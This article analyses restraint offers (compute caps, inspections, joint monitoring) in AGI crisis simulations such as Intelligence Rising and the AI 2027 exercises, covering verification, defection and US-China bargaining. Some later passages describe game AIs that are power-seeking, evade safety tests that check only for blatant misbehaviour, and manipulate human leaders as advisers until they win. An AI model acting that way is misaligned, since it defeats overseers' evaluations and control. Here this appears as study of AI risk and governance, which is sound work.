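# Offers of inspection, compute caps and joint monitoring in AI crisis exercises

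## What a restraint offer is and how the exercises are run

An AGI crisis exercise is a game or role-play in which people act for governments, companies or AI systems during a crisis over very advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that could at least match humans at every intellectual task, although experts disagree about the threshold. Universities and policy institutes run these exercises to see what officials, engineers and analysts do under pressure. In a common scenario, the United States and China are rivals, both close to AGI, and neither knows how far the other has got. One of them then proposes a limit, and the other has to decide whether to believe the offer.

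States in an AI race have reason to doubt each other's offers of restraint. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that advanced AI could leave states unsure of the balance of power and afraid of being overtaken. The paper warns of an intense security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival feel less safe. It also argues that at most one party can win such a race and that humanity could lose control of the technology, which gives both sides a reason to want a way out. A proposal to stop may therefore be sincere, but it may also be a way to get the rival to stop first.

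A restraint offer is a proposal to limit one's own AI development, usually on condition that the rival does the same. The simplest is a promise to slow down, which is easy to make but which the rival cannot check. Stronger offers include inspections, caps on computing power and joint monitoring, all of which rely on the fact that outsiders can count chips.

### Training compute

Developers train an AI model by repeatedly running data through it on specialised chips and adjusting it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training compute of the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

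An inspector who knows the number and type of chips in a data centre can calculate the most training the site could have done in a given time, without reading any code. Suppose, using made-up but plausible figures, that a site has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40% of that speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The total is about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of hardware-based enforcement, notes that an agreement can set its threshold as total compute (FLOP) or as processing speed (FLOP per second). The choice affects what inspectors would need to check under an offer. They can compare a speed limit with a chip count, but a slower site can still reach any given total by running for longer. If a site would reach a total in 100 days, it would take 200 days with half the chips. A limit on total compute applies directly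 to each training run, but checking it requires knowing what the chips were doing.

Access to computing power is much easier to restrict than access to data, algorithms or finished models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that large-scale training often needs thousands of chips in a building that draws a lot of power, that owners can keep people away from physical hardware, and that computing power is easy to measure. A small number of firms also dominate several steps of chip production. Training methods are much harder to count because researchers can carry them in their heads, so a limit on compute leaves each side free to get more out of the chips it has. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns of a hardware loophole as well. Progress in distributed training, which spreads one training run over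 several sites, may make small clusters useful in combination, including clusters that inspectors had excused from further checks because of their size.

### Inspections, caps and monitoring

An inspection offer is a restraint offer that lets the rival or a third party examine sites, chips, records or models. Wasil and colleagues distinguish visits to data centres, which show the size of a site and the hardware in it, from visits to chip factories, which show how much hardware is coming. Visits to AI developers would involve interviews, documents and perhaps code. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) mentions both routine inspections and challenge inspections, which a suspicious party demands. The offering side gives up secrecy and some sovereignty, and Wasil and colleagues expect a state's willingness to do this to depend on how tense relations are and how much it fears the technology.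 The rival learns what was in a particular place on a particular day. This gives it more than a promise would, because inspectors can find that the host's claims are false, but it learns little about sites the host never declared.

A compute cap is an agreed ceiling on the computation used to train a model, or on the chips a party may run. A party that offers one gives up its largest training runs and, if it has more chips than its rival, probably part of its lead. A cap is more precise than a promise to "slow down" because it defines a breach, such as a training run at twice the ceiling. But a cap by itself gives the rival no information about what is happening inside the other country, so without some means of checking, the rival still has to rely on a promise.

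Joint monitoring means continuing observation of AI development by both sides or by a shared body, rather than single visits. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), shows how far this could go. Its parties accept continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared sites, using methods that include measurements of power, heat and network characteristics. Where the methods cannot give enough assurance, the owners must switch the chips off, and inspectors or other approved mechanisms keep confirming that they stay off. Joint monitoring requires a government to give up more secrecy than the other offers do, and it prevents the government from leaving the agreement quietly. In return, the rival gets warning time. Wasil and colleagues want verification to be "early" as well as reliable, meaning that it exposes a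 violator before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. A government afraid of being overtaken may value that warning more than anything else it is offered.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as checking that all parties follow agreed-on rules. It concludes that states could eventually verify agreements on large-scale AI, but only after significant research and development. *How to Catch a GPU* distinguishes the rules of an agreement from the institution that enforces them and the technical mechanisms that detect violations. A cap is a rule, and inspections and monitoring are ways to check whether anyone is following it. A full offer would include both and specify what happens after a breach, but a player with ten minutes to negotiate may get no further than the rule.

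An offer can also begin with a pause in training. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a US-led project plan for pausing its frontier training if it faces imminent catastrophic risk. The United States would tell China about the pause, ideally provide verifiable evidence of the capabilities that caused the alarm, and start work towards a non-proliferation treaty. That evidence would show China why the project had paused, but China would still want inspection or monitoring to check that training had stopped.

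### How an exercise runs

The tabletop game Intelligence Rising has most of the mechanics usual in these exercises. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes four teams playing two states and two technology companies. In each turn the teams negotiate, choose up to two policy actions and divide their research effort among AI projects. They commit to these choices without knowing the other teams' choices, and a facilitator then resolves them all at once. Teams may keep actions or research secret, in which case the facilitator resolves them privately. According to the players' slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, at least one of the two actions must be public, and the facilitator rolls six-sided dice, with a five or six for success. A typical game lasts four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future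 of AI — through a board game*.

Under these rules, a team can announce a compute cap as its public action and, in the same turn, assign its researchers to a secret project that breaks it. According to the slides, a team can win by safely developing a transformative technology, but everyone loses if anyone develops one without sufficient safety measures or if global stability falls to zero.

Much of an exercise's outcome depends on the facilitator's rulings. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge small differences between facilitators, for instance in how they resolve the nationalisation of a company or decide whether an advanced system is safe. Facilitators would have the same discretion over an inspection. If a facilitator rules that inspectors miss a hidden data centre and the agreement breaks down as a result, the breakdown is partly due to that ruling.

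Rule-based games with opposing teams, such as Intelligence Rising, are one of three formats. In these games, a team of players acts as the rival, with its own goals and secrets, and the rules stay similar enough between games to allow some comparison.

Free-form role-play keeps the rival but drops most of the rules. Intelligence Rising began this way. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page from the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes an early version in which players could take any action, each turn represented two years, and an expert facilitator narrated the results of both public and secret moves. The exercises based on the forecast *AI 2027* are also free-form. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler recounts one with about a dozen people around a table and half-hour rounds that each represented a few months. He played the AI, and a dice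 roll determined its starting values. Players can invent offers that no rule-writer thought of, but the outcome of an offer depends heavily on who is playing and who is narrating.

In a committee exercise, one government deliberates and nobody plays the rival. RAND, an American research organisation, uses this format for its Day After AGI exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour sessions for ten to 16 people, who in the reported runs played members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee. The facilitator plays the national security adviser. The group receives a briefing on a crisis, debates courses of action and recommends one to the president, then repeats the process after the crisis changes. The exercise can show whether people acting for Washington would think of making an offer, and what they would want to know before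 trusting one from Beijing. Because RAND writes the scenario beforehand and nobody plays China, it cannot show how Beijing would respond to an offer.

### What can happen to an offer

Most of what a rival can do with a restraint offer falls under five outcomes. In this invented example, the American team proposes that for one year neither country train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

- Accepted and kept: the Chinese team agrees, and both teams stay under the ceiling for the year.
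- Accepted and broken: the Chinese team agrees in public and secretly starts a larger training run. Breaking an agreement one has accepted, whether secretly or openly, is called defection, and the American team could equally be the one to do it.
- Refused: the Chinese team declines because it is behind and expects the cap to freeze the gap.
- Unanswered: a crisis over Taiwan takes up the rest of the turn, and nobody comes back to the proposal.
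- Taken for deception: the Chinese team decides that the Americans have a secret project close to completion and want China to stand still while they finish. It speeds up.

A rival that takes an offer for deception will often refuse it, so the two outcomes may differ only in the reason. An offer belongs under deception only where there is evidence that the rival thought it was a trick. Without the players' reasoning, we can say only that the rival refused. Agreements that hold are also hard to identify, because a cap that one side has secretly broken looks to the other side exactly like a cap that both have kept. Only someone who saw the secret moves can tell them apart. Silence in a committee exercise does not count as "unanswered", since there was nobody to answer.

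### What an exercise can and cannot show

None of this shows how often real governments would accept or break such offers. RAND's *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016) says that a wargame cannot prove a theory, because too many variables are in play and it is doubtful how far behaviour in a game carries over to reality. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Story Right about Wargaming* describes wargames as messy, unrepeatable events that are experiments only if painstakingly designed as such. *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, also from War on the Rocks, advises anyone who wants a number to use a different tool.

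An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, adds that organisers generally play a wargame only once, which leaves no control case to compare it with. This is less true of AGI exercises. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games, and Girven, writing about RAND's programme, counts 52 runs across nine scenarios in about a year. But repeating a game does not by itself provide a control. To find out whether inspections make a cap more believable, organisers would have to run the same crisis many times with comparable players and include inspections in only half the runs. RAND has a different purpose, which Girven describes as "not prediction but preparedness".

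The players are another problem, perhaps the largest for this subject. At least 39 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games included people with expert knowledge of AI development or governance, or in training for those fields. Their expertise probably makes the moves more realistic, but it also means that many players arrived already worried about AI risk. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States, eight entirely online, and the rest in Belgium, Sweden, France and Singapore. None took place in person in China, so the Chinese team's response to an American offer was in most cases probably an outsider's guess at what Beijing would do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even US citizens were not good at switching quickly between playing presidents of different parties, and playing the leadership of a rival state is presumably harder. Playing a superintelligence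 is harder still, and Adler, who played one, admits that his plans were probably all worse than a real one's.

Players also have only an afternoon to build the trust that governments might spend years on, which probably makes agreement harder than in reality. But no real country is at risk if they guess wrong, which may make agreement easier. There is no good way to tell how far these effects cancel out.

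Exercises are better at showing which options people choose and what reasons they give than at showing how often governments would make the same choices. If an experienced official turns down a compute cap because inspectors would learn the location of every large data centre, that single game shows that the objection exists and that a future proposal needs to answer it. Ten more games with the same objection would make it harder to dismiss as one player's quirk, but would still not show how often a real government would act on it.

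## The facilitators' record of 43 Intelligence Rising games

The people who ran Intelligence Rising have written probably the fullest published account of what rival teams do with agreements. Gruetzemacher and colleagues released their study as a preprint in October 2024 and published it in *Futures* in 2025. It covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Three of the four authors, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and James Fox, helped design the game and ran the sessions. The fourth, Alexander Saeri, ran no sessions and led the work of turning the others' memories into findings.

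### How the facilitators compiled the record

The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, describing its main events and rating how far eleven themes had featured, including agreements between states or companies. Facilitators completed the form for only 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the games. Saeri gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms, and each then listed answers to three questions: what policymakers need to know, which storylines and behaviours kept recurring, and how the facilitator's own views had changed. The three facilitators then grouped their answers as virtual sticky notes and agreed on a label for each group.

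Gruetzemacher and colleagues report patterns, using words such as "usually", "often" and "in a few games". They do not count how many restraint offers players made, or how many the rival accepted, refused or broke. The forms might have allowed them to count agreements in 17 games, but they published no such count. Findings from the other 26 games rest largely on memory, which in some cases went back almost four years, and people probably remember a treaty that collapsed into war better than one that held quietly. The facilitators also regularly swapped lessons between games, as the authors acknowledge, so agreement among three facilitators is weaker support than agreement among three separate observers would be.

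The study also does not narrate any single game from start to finish, although the players of one Intelligence Rising game have published their own accounts of it. Instead, it describes what happened across many groups of players. Because the record-keeping was weak, a claim that something "usually" happened could easily be off by a good deal. Claims that no team ever did something are more reliable, since a facilitator would probably remember an exception.

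### The rules that bear on an offer

Teams advance along a technology tree, a chart showing which discoveries depend on others. The version used in these games has two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Basic research at the fourth and highest level makes possible radically transformative AI (RTAI), by which Gruetzemacher and colleagues mean AI that changes society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. In the game, RTAI can be either AGI, which the rules treat as a system that pursues goals of its own, or comprehensive AI services, a broad collection of AI tools with no single agent in charge.

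Teams draw on a single stock of research capacity for this research, which combines researchers, data and computing power. A team could promise to stop at a given level of the tree, or to leave its researchers idle, but under the basic rules it had no separate stock of computing power to cap. The facilitators created a mechanism for computing power at one participant's request, but the 43 games are still much better evidence about agreements to slow or share development than about compute caps.

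Each team also has soft power, hard power, cyber power and a budget. Players usually built up hard power in public, since armies are difficult to hide, but they could often build up cyber power through secret actions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that hard power tended to destabilise games less than cyber power did, and they suggest that its visibility may be the reason. If they are right, this slightly supports joint monitoring, because rivals seem to tolerate a build-up better when they can see it. Their alternative explanation is that players saw cyber attacks as violating fewer norms than military ones, and so may have used them more readily.

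When a team is ready to deploy RTAI, a dice roll determines whether the system is safe. Several teams often reach this point on the final turn. Each rolls separately, and the story ends badly if any roll fails. If every system had an 80% chance of being safe (an invented figure), the chance of a good ending would be 80% with one developer, 64% with two and 51% with three. An agreement that left one careful developer in place of three would therefore help everybody, including the teams that stood aside. But the team chosen as the developer also gets to win, and the facilitators describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, meaning that players tend to treat one team's gain as another's loss.

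### The defection check

The clearest evidence on broken agreements comes from an optional rule that the facilitators call the defection check. It applies once the teams have signed a treaty on AI, typically one led by the United States and China with the companies' support. The facilitator tells the parties how easy it would be to cheat, based on how much effort they put into verification. A treaty with a well-funded inspectorate, for example, would be harder to cheat on than a joint statement. The facilitator then asks each party in secret whether it will comply or try to defect, and each answers without knowing what the others have said.

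Only a few of the 43 games produced an agreement to slow RTAI or develop it jointly. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, at least one party to such an agreement usually defects, and it is a team with significant research capacity. This is not surprising, because a team near the top of the technology tree might need only one more turn to reach RTAI, while a team with little research capacity could break the agreement and still not get there.

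"At least one" is a weaker result than it may sound. If all four teams have signed and each independently keeps its word 84% of the time, the chance that all four comply is 0.84⁴, or just under 50%, so slightly more than half of such treaties would see a defection. The facilitators' finding is therefore compatible with players who are mostly honest, but also with players who cheat nearly every time, and without counts we can't tell which is right. The difference may matter little to whether the treaty works, because the restraint of three leading developers does not stop the race if the fourth carries on in secret.

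This evidence calls for caution, partly because the check itself can encourage defection. A facilitator asks a team that signed in good faith and has moved on to other business whether it wants to cheat, and people who have come to play a game may find that hard to resist. The question makes explicit a choice that real governments always have, but they do not usually face it as two options presented neutrally. The rule is also optional, and the authors do not say in how many games facilitators used it or how they decided when to.

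A more basic difficulty is that the rule itself makes cheating harder as verification improves. If players cheated less under well-verified treaties, they were responding to the designers' assumption, so the games cannot show how well inspections work. At most, the games could show how players respond when someone they trust tells them that cheating will be hard, but the study does not break defections down by the strength of the treaty.

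The record also does not report why teams defected. Some may have wanted to win, while others may have expected the rival to cheat and feared being the only honest party. The reason matters when designing an offer, because a team that cheats out of fear might stop if it could see what the rival was doing, whereas a team that cheats for advantage would need a high chance of getting caught and something to lose. Adding one question to the defection check, about each team's reason, would have helped distinguish these motives.

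### Late talks and the last turn

Most attempts at agreement seem to have come late. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that races often led to negotiations in the endgame, particularly when players portrayed the two countries' leaders realistically. Under time pressure, the players usually failed to find terms that satisfied both states. When they did draft a hurried agreement, defections often followed, and then cyber or military conflict in the last minutes of the game. The study rarely gives the reasons for a refusal, so it is unknown how many offers the rival took for deception.

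What each side expected to happen without a deal helps to explain the failures. In quite a few games, the team that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from reaching RTAI. The facilitators give the example of a joint cyber operation by China and Tencent, meant to halt Alphabet's research or put the two in a position to steal the result. A team that thinks such an attack will work has less need of a treaty, and a leader that expects to finish before the attack arrives may also feel less need of one.

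The facilitators count theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or secret research methods among the most common events across all games, and victims often found out only near the end. A theft could change the order of the race within a single turn. A leading team that agreed to pause would also have left its most valuable possession exposed to a rival with better hackers. Inspectors who count chips would not help much, since a team that steals a model does not need to train it.

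Some of the bad faith in the closing minutes may have arisen because players knew the game was about to end. A party that breaks an agreement can lose the benefits of later cooperation, but on the last turn there are none to lose. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that secretly breaking a treaty gains a team three points at once, and that the rival responds by ending cooperation worth one point a turn. With five turns to go, the team gains three points by cheating but loses five. With one turn to go it loses only one, and on the last turn it loses nothing. If both teams expect cheating on the last turn, the threat to end cooperation won't deter cheating on the turn before either, because there will be no cooperation left to end.

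Players probably do not reason as strictly as that, and they may not know exactly which turn will be the last. According to CSER, exercises often cover ten to 14 years of game time, or five to seven turns of two years each. By the fourth hour, though, a player who checks the clock can tell roughly how much game time is left.

The late defections may reflect more than players knowing that the game was about to end. Real politics has no scheduled final turn, but the arrival of RTAI might work like one. If the first state to deploy it becomes too strong for anyone to punish, the moment before deployment is effectively a last turn, and governments could see it approaching too. The facilitators' games do not separate the effect of the scheduled ending from that of RTAI's approach. Organisers could begin to do so by hiding the end point from players, or by rolling a die after each turn to decide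 whether the game continues. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report having tried either.

### Companies that sign and carry on

A treaty between governments depends on how well they control the companies doing the research. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that in most games, most teams used underhanded tactics in private while posing as honest and denouncing others in public. In one of their examples, Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing the frontier of AI capability until all the safety research is complete, then pursues the banned research in secret. They give this as an illustration of a common pattern and do not say how many games went this way.

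American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did. If an American team tried to nationalise a company, the facilitator might require extra dice rolls to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. More commonly, the result was a public-private partnership, which often left the company with the final say on deploying RTAI. A Chinese team therefore had good reason to hesitate over an American offer even if it believed the president, who often could not promise that Alphabet or Microsoft would comply. The extra rolls were the facilitators' choice, and American offers would have been more reliable if the facilitators had assumed that Washington has more power over its technology companies.

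Players rarely made audits a priority, despite the amount of deception in the games. The study does not explain why, but the rules suggest two possible reasons. A government has only two policy actions a turn, and an audit uses one of them for a benefit that may not appear until later. Players also had to think of the policy themselves. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" based on research into how to govern advanced AI, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded the games that used it from the study. Players with a ready-made list of policies might have chosen verification more often. The rarity of audits is therefore fairly good evidence that people under pressure do not think of them first, but it doesn't show much about whether they would refuse an audit if someone proposed one.

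No team in the observed games chose to delay deploying RTAI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team that choice in almost all games. Many players also came from backgrounds where people worry about AI safety.

This finding is harder to interpret. Teams made the choice at the end of a long afternoon, when waiting would have meant stopping just before the climax, and a team that waited alone might have lost to a rival that was about to deploy. The facilitators also noticed companies trying to avoid paying for safety by themselves, by persuading governments to fund or coordinate it. The games don't support an offer that depends on a developer voluntarily holding back at the very end.

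### Elections

The American team faces an election every two turns, or every four years of game time. The facilitator decides the result by rolling dice and considering conditions such as unemployment, the economy and foreign interference. A game of five to seven turns therefore contains two or three elections, and any agreement that lasts more than two turns has to survive at least one.

Many agreements did not survive intact, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues. When the US presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the new team often dropped the previous strategy, and other states could no longer rely on existing trust and agreements. The size of the effect depended on how players portrayed the new president. American teams also sometimes spent their actions on winning upcoming elections, which left fewer for other goals. In a March 2025 interview for Axios' *Seeing the future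 of AI*, Gruetzemacher called race conditions "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States".

Even a sincere American offer may not last long. A Chinese team that gives up two turns of research in return for an American promise could face a new president before it receives anything. It might reasonably prefer terms under which both sides exchange concessions in the same turn.

It is unclear how strong the effect is. The designers wrote US elections into the rules, but the study describes no comparable rule for a change of leadership or policy in Beijing, so China could be expected to look like the steadier partner. The finding about Republican presidents also depends on how the players, mostly young, educated and affluent Europeans and North Americans, imagined those presidents. Their portrayals varied widely, which the facilitators took as a sign of how uncertain the real outcome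 would be. The mechanism is plausible, but the games give little basis for saying how often it would operate.

### When agreements went better

Some games ended well. Gruetzemacher and colleagues associate the best chances with early recognition of the problem, trust built over years of game time, and eventually a treaty with rigorous verification that covers companies as well as states. Cooperation included sharing research findings, working jointly on safety and adopting common regulation. Pausing development before AGI or comprehensive AI services also frequently led to better outcomes, since it left time to check that the systems were safe, although the researchers concede that such caution is perhaps less realistic.

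This is consistent with the finding that nobody delayed deployment. Players who pause lower down the technology tree give up an advantage they do not yet have, while those at the top are one dice roll from the prize and others may be trying to reach it too. If real governments behave the same way, the same offer would have a better chance several years before AGI than several weeks before it.

An earlier paper on the game, *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019), reached broadly similar conclusions from more than 30 events, most of them held before the current rules existed. It found that agreements were easier to reach when cooperation began early and then expanded, when players were inclined to help one another, or when everyone recognised a common threat, such as a dangerous technology close to completion or a major accident. Under a common threat,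 players would sometimes even forgive earlier spying and sabotage. This is hard to reconcile with the later finding that talks usually fail in the endgame, when the threat is greatest. One possible explanation is that fear makes players willing to sign, but too little time remains to set up the verification that would make signing worthwhile.

The remark about helpful players also exposes a weakness in the case for early trust-building. Groups that cooperate in the first turn may be made up of cooperative people, who would have kept their agreements whenever they made them. The facilitators did not assign some groups to start talks early and others late, so they cannot separate the effect of timing from the effect of the players' temperament. In every game, a designer who already thought coordination was important narrated the results. Cooperation did not guarantee a good outcome. When a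 treaty held and nobody managed to violate it, the facilitator typically still called for a dice roll to represent the difficulty of governing the world's AI and making RTAI safe.

### Guarantees of autonomy

Most restraint offers address the danger that somebody builds an unsafe system. The facilitators came to think that the trailing state also fears a perfectly safe RTAI in its rival's hands, since the rival could use it to dominate the world and fix its own values in place indefinitely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues frequently saw strong safety efforts fail in the endgame because the state that was behind started a conflict to prevent its adversary's permanent supremacy. Better safety inspections would not have eased its fear of that supremacy.

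The facilitators therefore came to regard agreements that protect each state's autonomy and values as often necessary for the best outcomes. Under such an agreement, whichever side develops RTAI first promises to let the other keep its own form of government and develop its own RTAI, perhaps with some restrictions. If losing the race no longer means losing its independence, the side that is behind has less reason to attack and more reason to accept a limit. The facilitators, who describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, say that over the years they became more accepting of a Chinese victory, especially under an agreement of this kind.

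The difficulty is that the promise falls due after one side has won. Take the authors' own hypothetical, in which China agrees to let Western states build independent systems and then gets to RTAI first. Before that point, China has a reason to make the promise, because it wants to avoid an attack. Afterwards it may be strong enough to ignore any complaint, and the West, knowing this in advance, has little reason to believe the promise when China makes it. An American promise to China has the same defect. (Game theorists call this a commitment problem.)

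An enforceable guarantee would have to constrain the winner before it wins. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest building technical measures into the AI systems, with outside oversight of development to confirm that the measures are in place. They note that this would require unprecedented cooperation on each state's most sensitive national security technology. Such oversight would also be much more intrusive than counting chips, because confirming that a system will respect another country's independence means understanding the system, and perhaps seeing the secrets its owner least wants to share.

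Even if the guarantee could be enforced, the parties would need to agree on what autonomy covers. Both sides would have to let a form of government they oppose continue indefinitely. Taiwan is an obvious problem because Beijing and Washington disagree on what its autonomy would mean, and the paper also mentions Russia's annexations and the division of Korea. In one intermediate case, Western states that had to rely on a Chinese RTAI applying Chinese censorship rules would keep their governments but might lose some of what they wanted the guarantee to protect.

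The evidence here is weaker than the evidence on defections. It comes from the part of the study where the facilitators describe how their own views changed, and they do not report how many games included an autonomy guarantee or whether the winner ever honoured one. They repeatedly saw states attack out of fear of domination, but the idea that a guarantee would have stopped those attacks is only a reasonable inference.

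### China as outsiders play it

Whether an autonomy guarantee or any other offer would work on Beijing depends on what Beijing wants, and the games provide their weakest evidence on that question. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that their mostly Western players were much more comfortable portraying Western actors than China and Chinese companies. They add that confident players may still portray an actor inaccurately, so the American side of the game may not be reliable either.

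These players portrayed China as rational and consistent, at least as serious about AI safety as the United States, and in firm control of its companies. Players on the Chinese government and company teams usually sat at one table and planned their moves together, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams and not told them to cooperate. Some of this may be true of the real China. Some of it probably reflects how people interested in AI safety act when given a powerful state to run, and some may reflect a Western idea of how Chinese government works.

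The distortion could push the results in either direction. A Chinese team full of people worried about AI risk may accept an American offer that the real leadership would reject as an attempt to preserve an American lead. Players who see China mainly as a rival might break a treaty that the real leadership would keep, because they believe Beijing would break it. In both cases the facilitator would record a Chinese decision, and the study gives no way to tell how much it reflects China's likely behavior and how much the player's own views. The authors call for games run by other teams in other parts of the world. Games with Chinese officials or scholars on the Chinese team, and perhaps on the American team as well, would test much better which offers a Chinese government might believe.

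## Single games reported by their players

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising rarely recorded why a team refused or broke an agreement. Players who write about their own games give reasons, but each describes only one or two games and helped decide the outcome. The most useful of these accounts compares two exercises by the AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote *AI 2027*. The United States got the pause in AI development it wanted in one exercise, but China sought a pause in the other and failed.

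### An American pause and a Chinese one

The first exercise used a scenario close to Plan A, the group's written proposal for a verified deal between the United States and China. It assumed an American government more competent, and more afraid of losing control of AI, than the players expected the real one to be. The United States led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. The written plan follows the same course. *Introducing Plan A* explains that an American president proposes the deal and China agrees.

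In the second exercise, "Optimal China", China was the side played as competent and fearful. The Chinese team treated both an AI catastrophe and American dominance in AI as unacceptable. Those playing AI companies, the safety community and Europe acted roughly as they expected those groups to act in reality. China pushed for a pause, the United States would not agree, and the AIs won easily.

Someone who played in both games attributes the difference to what each side could expect without a deal. In the first game, the United States could have won the race by accepting some risk of an AI takeover. China would then have lost, so it was happy to take almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. The player does not give the terms of the counterproposal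 or the pause, including any inspections or monitoring.

In the second game the United States was still ahead, but neither its government nor its leading company cared much about the risk. Even if China had been ahead in safety research and had put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power, it would have had nothing to offer them.

The scenario told the Chinese team to fear AI, so its wish for a pause was sincere. It still didn't get one, and if the player's explanation is right, it wouldn't have even if the Americans had fully believed it. Verification can reassure a leader that a rival will keep an agreement, but it doesn't give the leader a reason to want one.

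### When a leader prefers a pause

How much the leader fears AI can determine whether it prefers to race or pause. As an invented example, suppose a race that ends safely leaves the United States with 90% of the influence over the future and China with 10%. A pause gives China time to catch up, so the split becomes 80% and 20%. Suppose also that an AI takeover leaves both with nothing, and that a pause removes this risk. If the chance of a takeover during a race is *r*, racing is worth 90(1 − *r*) to the United States and pausing is worth 80. The two are equal when *r* is one in nine, or about 11%, and pausing is worth more when *r* is higher.

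A president who puts the risk at 30% values the race at 63 and should take the pause, while one who puts it at 2% values the race at 88.2 and should refuse. China does better with the pause at any level of risk, because the pause is worth 20 to it and the race is worth only 10(1 − *r*).

To get a different answer from the second president, China would have to change one of these numbers, perhaps by raising the American estimate of the risk. In "Optimal China", the AI was power-seeking, but the American companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly checked for blatant misbehaviour, which the AI avoided. A Chinese team that was ahead in safety research might have offered a better test or a joint demonstration of the danger. It is unclear whether the team tried. The Americans would also have had reason to distrust a warning from a rival that stood to gain from a pause.

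China could also have asked for less. If it put the risk of takeover at 40%, it would expect only 6 from the race, and would gain from a pause that left it with 8 and the United States with 92. A US president who saw no danger should still prefer 92 to the 90 expected from the race. But the Chinese team's role ruled out accepting American dominance, so the scenario may have excluded the concession most likely to work. The claim that any worried state that is behind has "nothing to offer" is probably too strong.

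The numbers may also explain why a follower can accept a leader's offer more easily than a leader can accept a follower's. If the United States proposes a pause and then cheats, China ends up behind, which is roughly where it expected to be without a deal. If the United States accepts a Chinese pause and China cheats, the United States may lose its lead. The leader therefore needs much better verification, unless it is so afraid of AI that it would rather risk being overtaken than keep developing it.

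The two games differed in more than the proposer's nationality, which weakens the comparison. The leading country was afraid of AI in the first game but not in the second, so the results might show only that a pause requires the leading country to be afraid, whoever proposes it. A game in which a worried China proposes a pause to an equally worried United States would help to separate the two explanations, as would one in which China has more chips.

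The comparison is also between only two runs. The AI player drew the AI's goals from a range that included both friendly and hostile ones, so the AIs in the two games may have been quite different. The author played under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what was said but not reveal who said it, and does not disclose his or her own role. A remark that China had nothing to offer would mean something different coming from a member of the Chinese team than from the American who turned the offer down.

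### Whether China could have pushed harder

"Optimal China" began about nine months before superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, agreed that China's position was difficult but thought China could have played more boldly by pressing for a deal early. He wanted to run the scenario again to see whether China could win.

An early offer would at least have reached the American president before AI advisers became necessary. As the AIs became more persuasive, everyone with power needed such advisers to keep up, and the AIs exploited any conflict between humans for their own ends. A president who receives a proposal to pause in the eighth month may therefore discuss it with an adviser that wants to keep going. Nine months is also very little time to build data centres or assemble a coalition. But Kokotajlo's suggestion does not fully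 answer the argument about leverage, because a president who is not worried about AI could refuse just as easily in the first month.

The other way to play boldly is to make it dangerous to refuse an offer. During the game, someone used non-nuclear missiles to destroy data centres and, with them, much of the world's stock of AI chips. The player does not say who fired or whose sites they hit. With fewer chips left, each month of production in Taiwan made up a larger share of the world's supply. Inspectors enforcing a compute cap would soon have had to recount the chips, and a party with access to new production could have quickly exceeded the cap.

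A threat of war might be worth more in negotiations than the player's account implies. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, recorded in November 2024, Nathan Labenz describes another exercise, which he had just played at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley. Kokotajlo also helped organise it. In the game, China was slightly behind and had fewer chips. As it became clear that an American superintelligence might soon leave Beijing without options, the two countries went to war over Taiwan. Before rolling the dice, the players estimated each side's chance of winning, and on average gave the United States between a third and two thirds.

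At those odds, winning the race is a much less attractive fallback, and China's agreement not to fight is a valuable offer. The threat of fighting would be hard to control, though. In the Berkeley game, the American president gave control of the military to an AI whose values nobody knew, because it promised to win the war. The AI won, and China accepted a face-saving peace. The players learned only afterwards that the AI was benign.

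There is also reason to doubt that China would take "almost any deal". Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a shared fear of AI does not settle who keeps the lead, who sets the limits and who inspects sites linked to the military. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American advantage as containment. Access to American research would make the deal more attractive to China, but Washington would probably refuse to grant it. This objection seems stronger for real governments than for players, who have no parliament, army or public to answer to. A Chinese team's acceptance after a few hours of play is therefore weak evidence of what the Politburo would accept.

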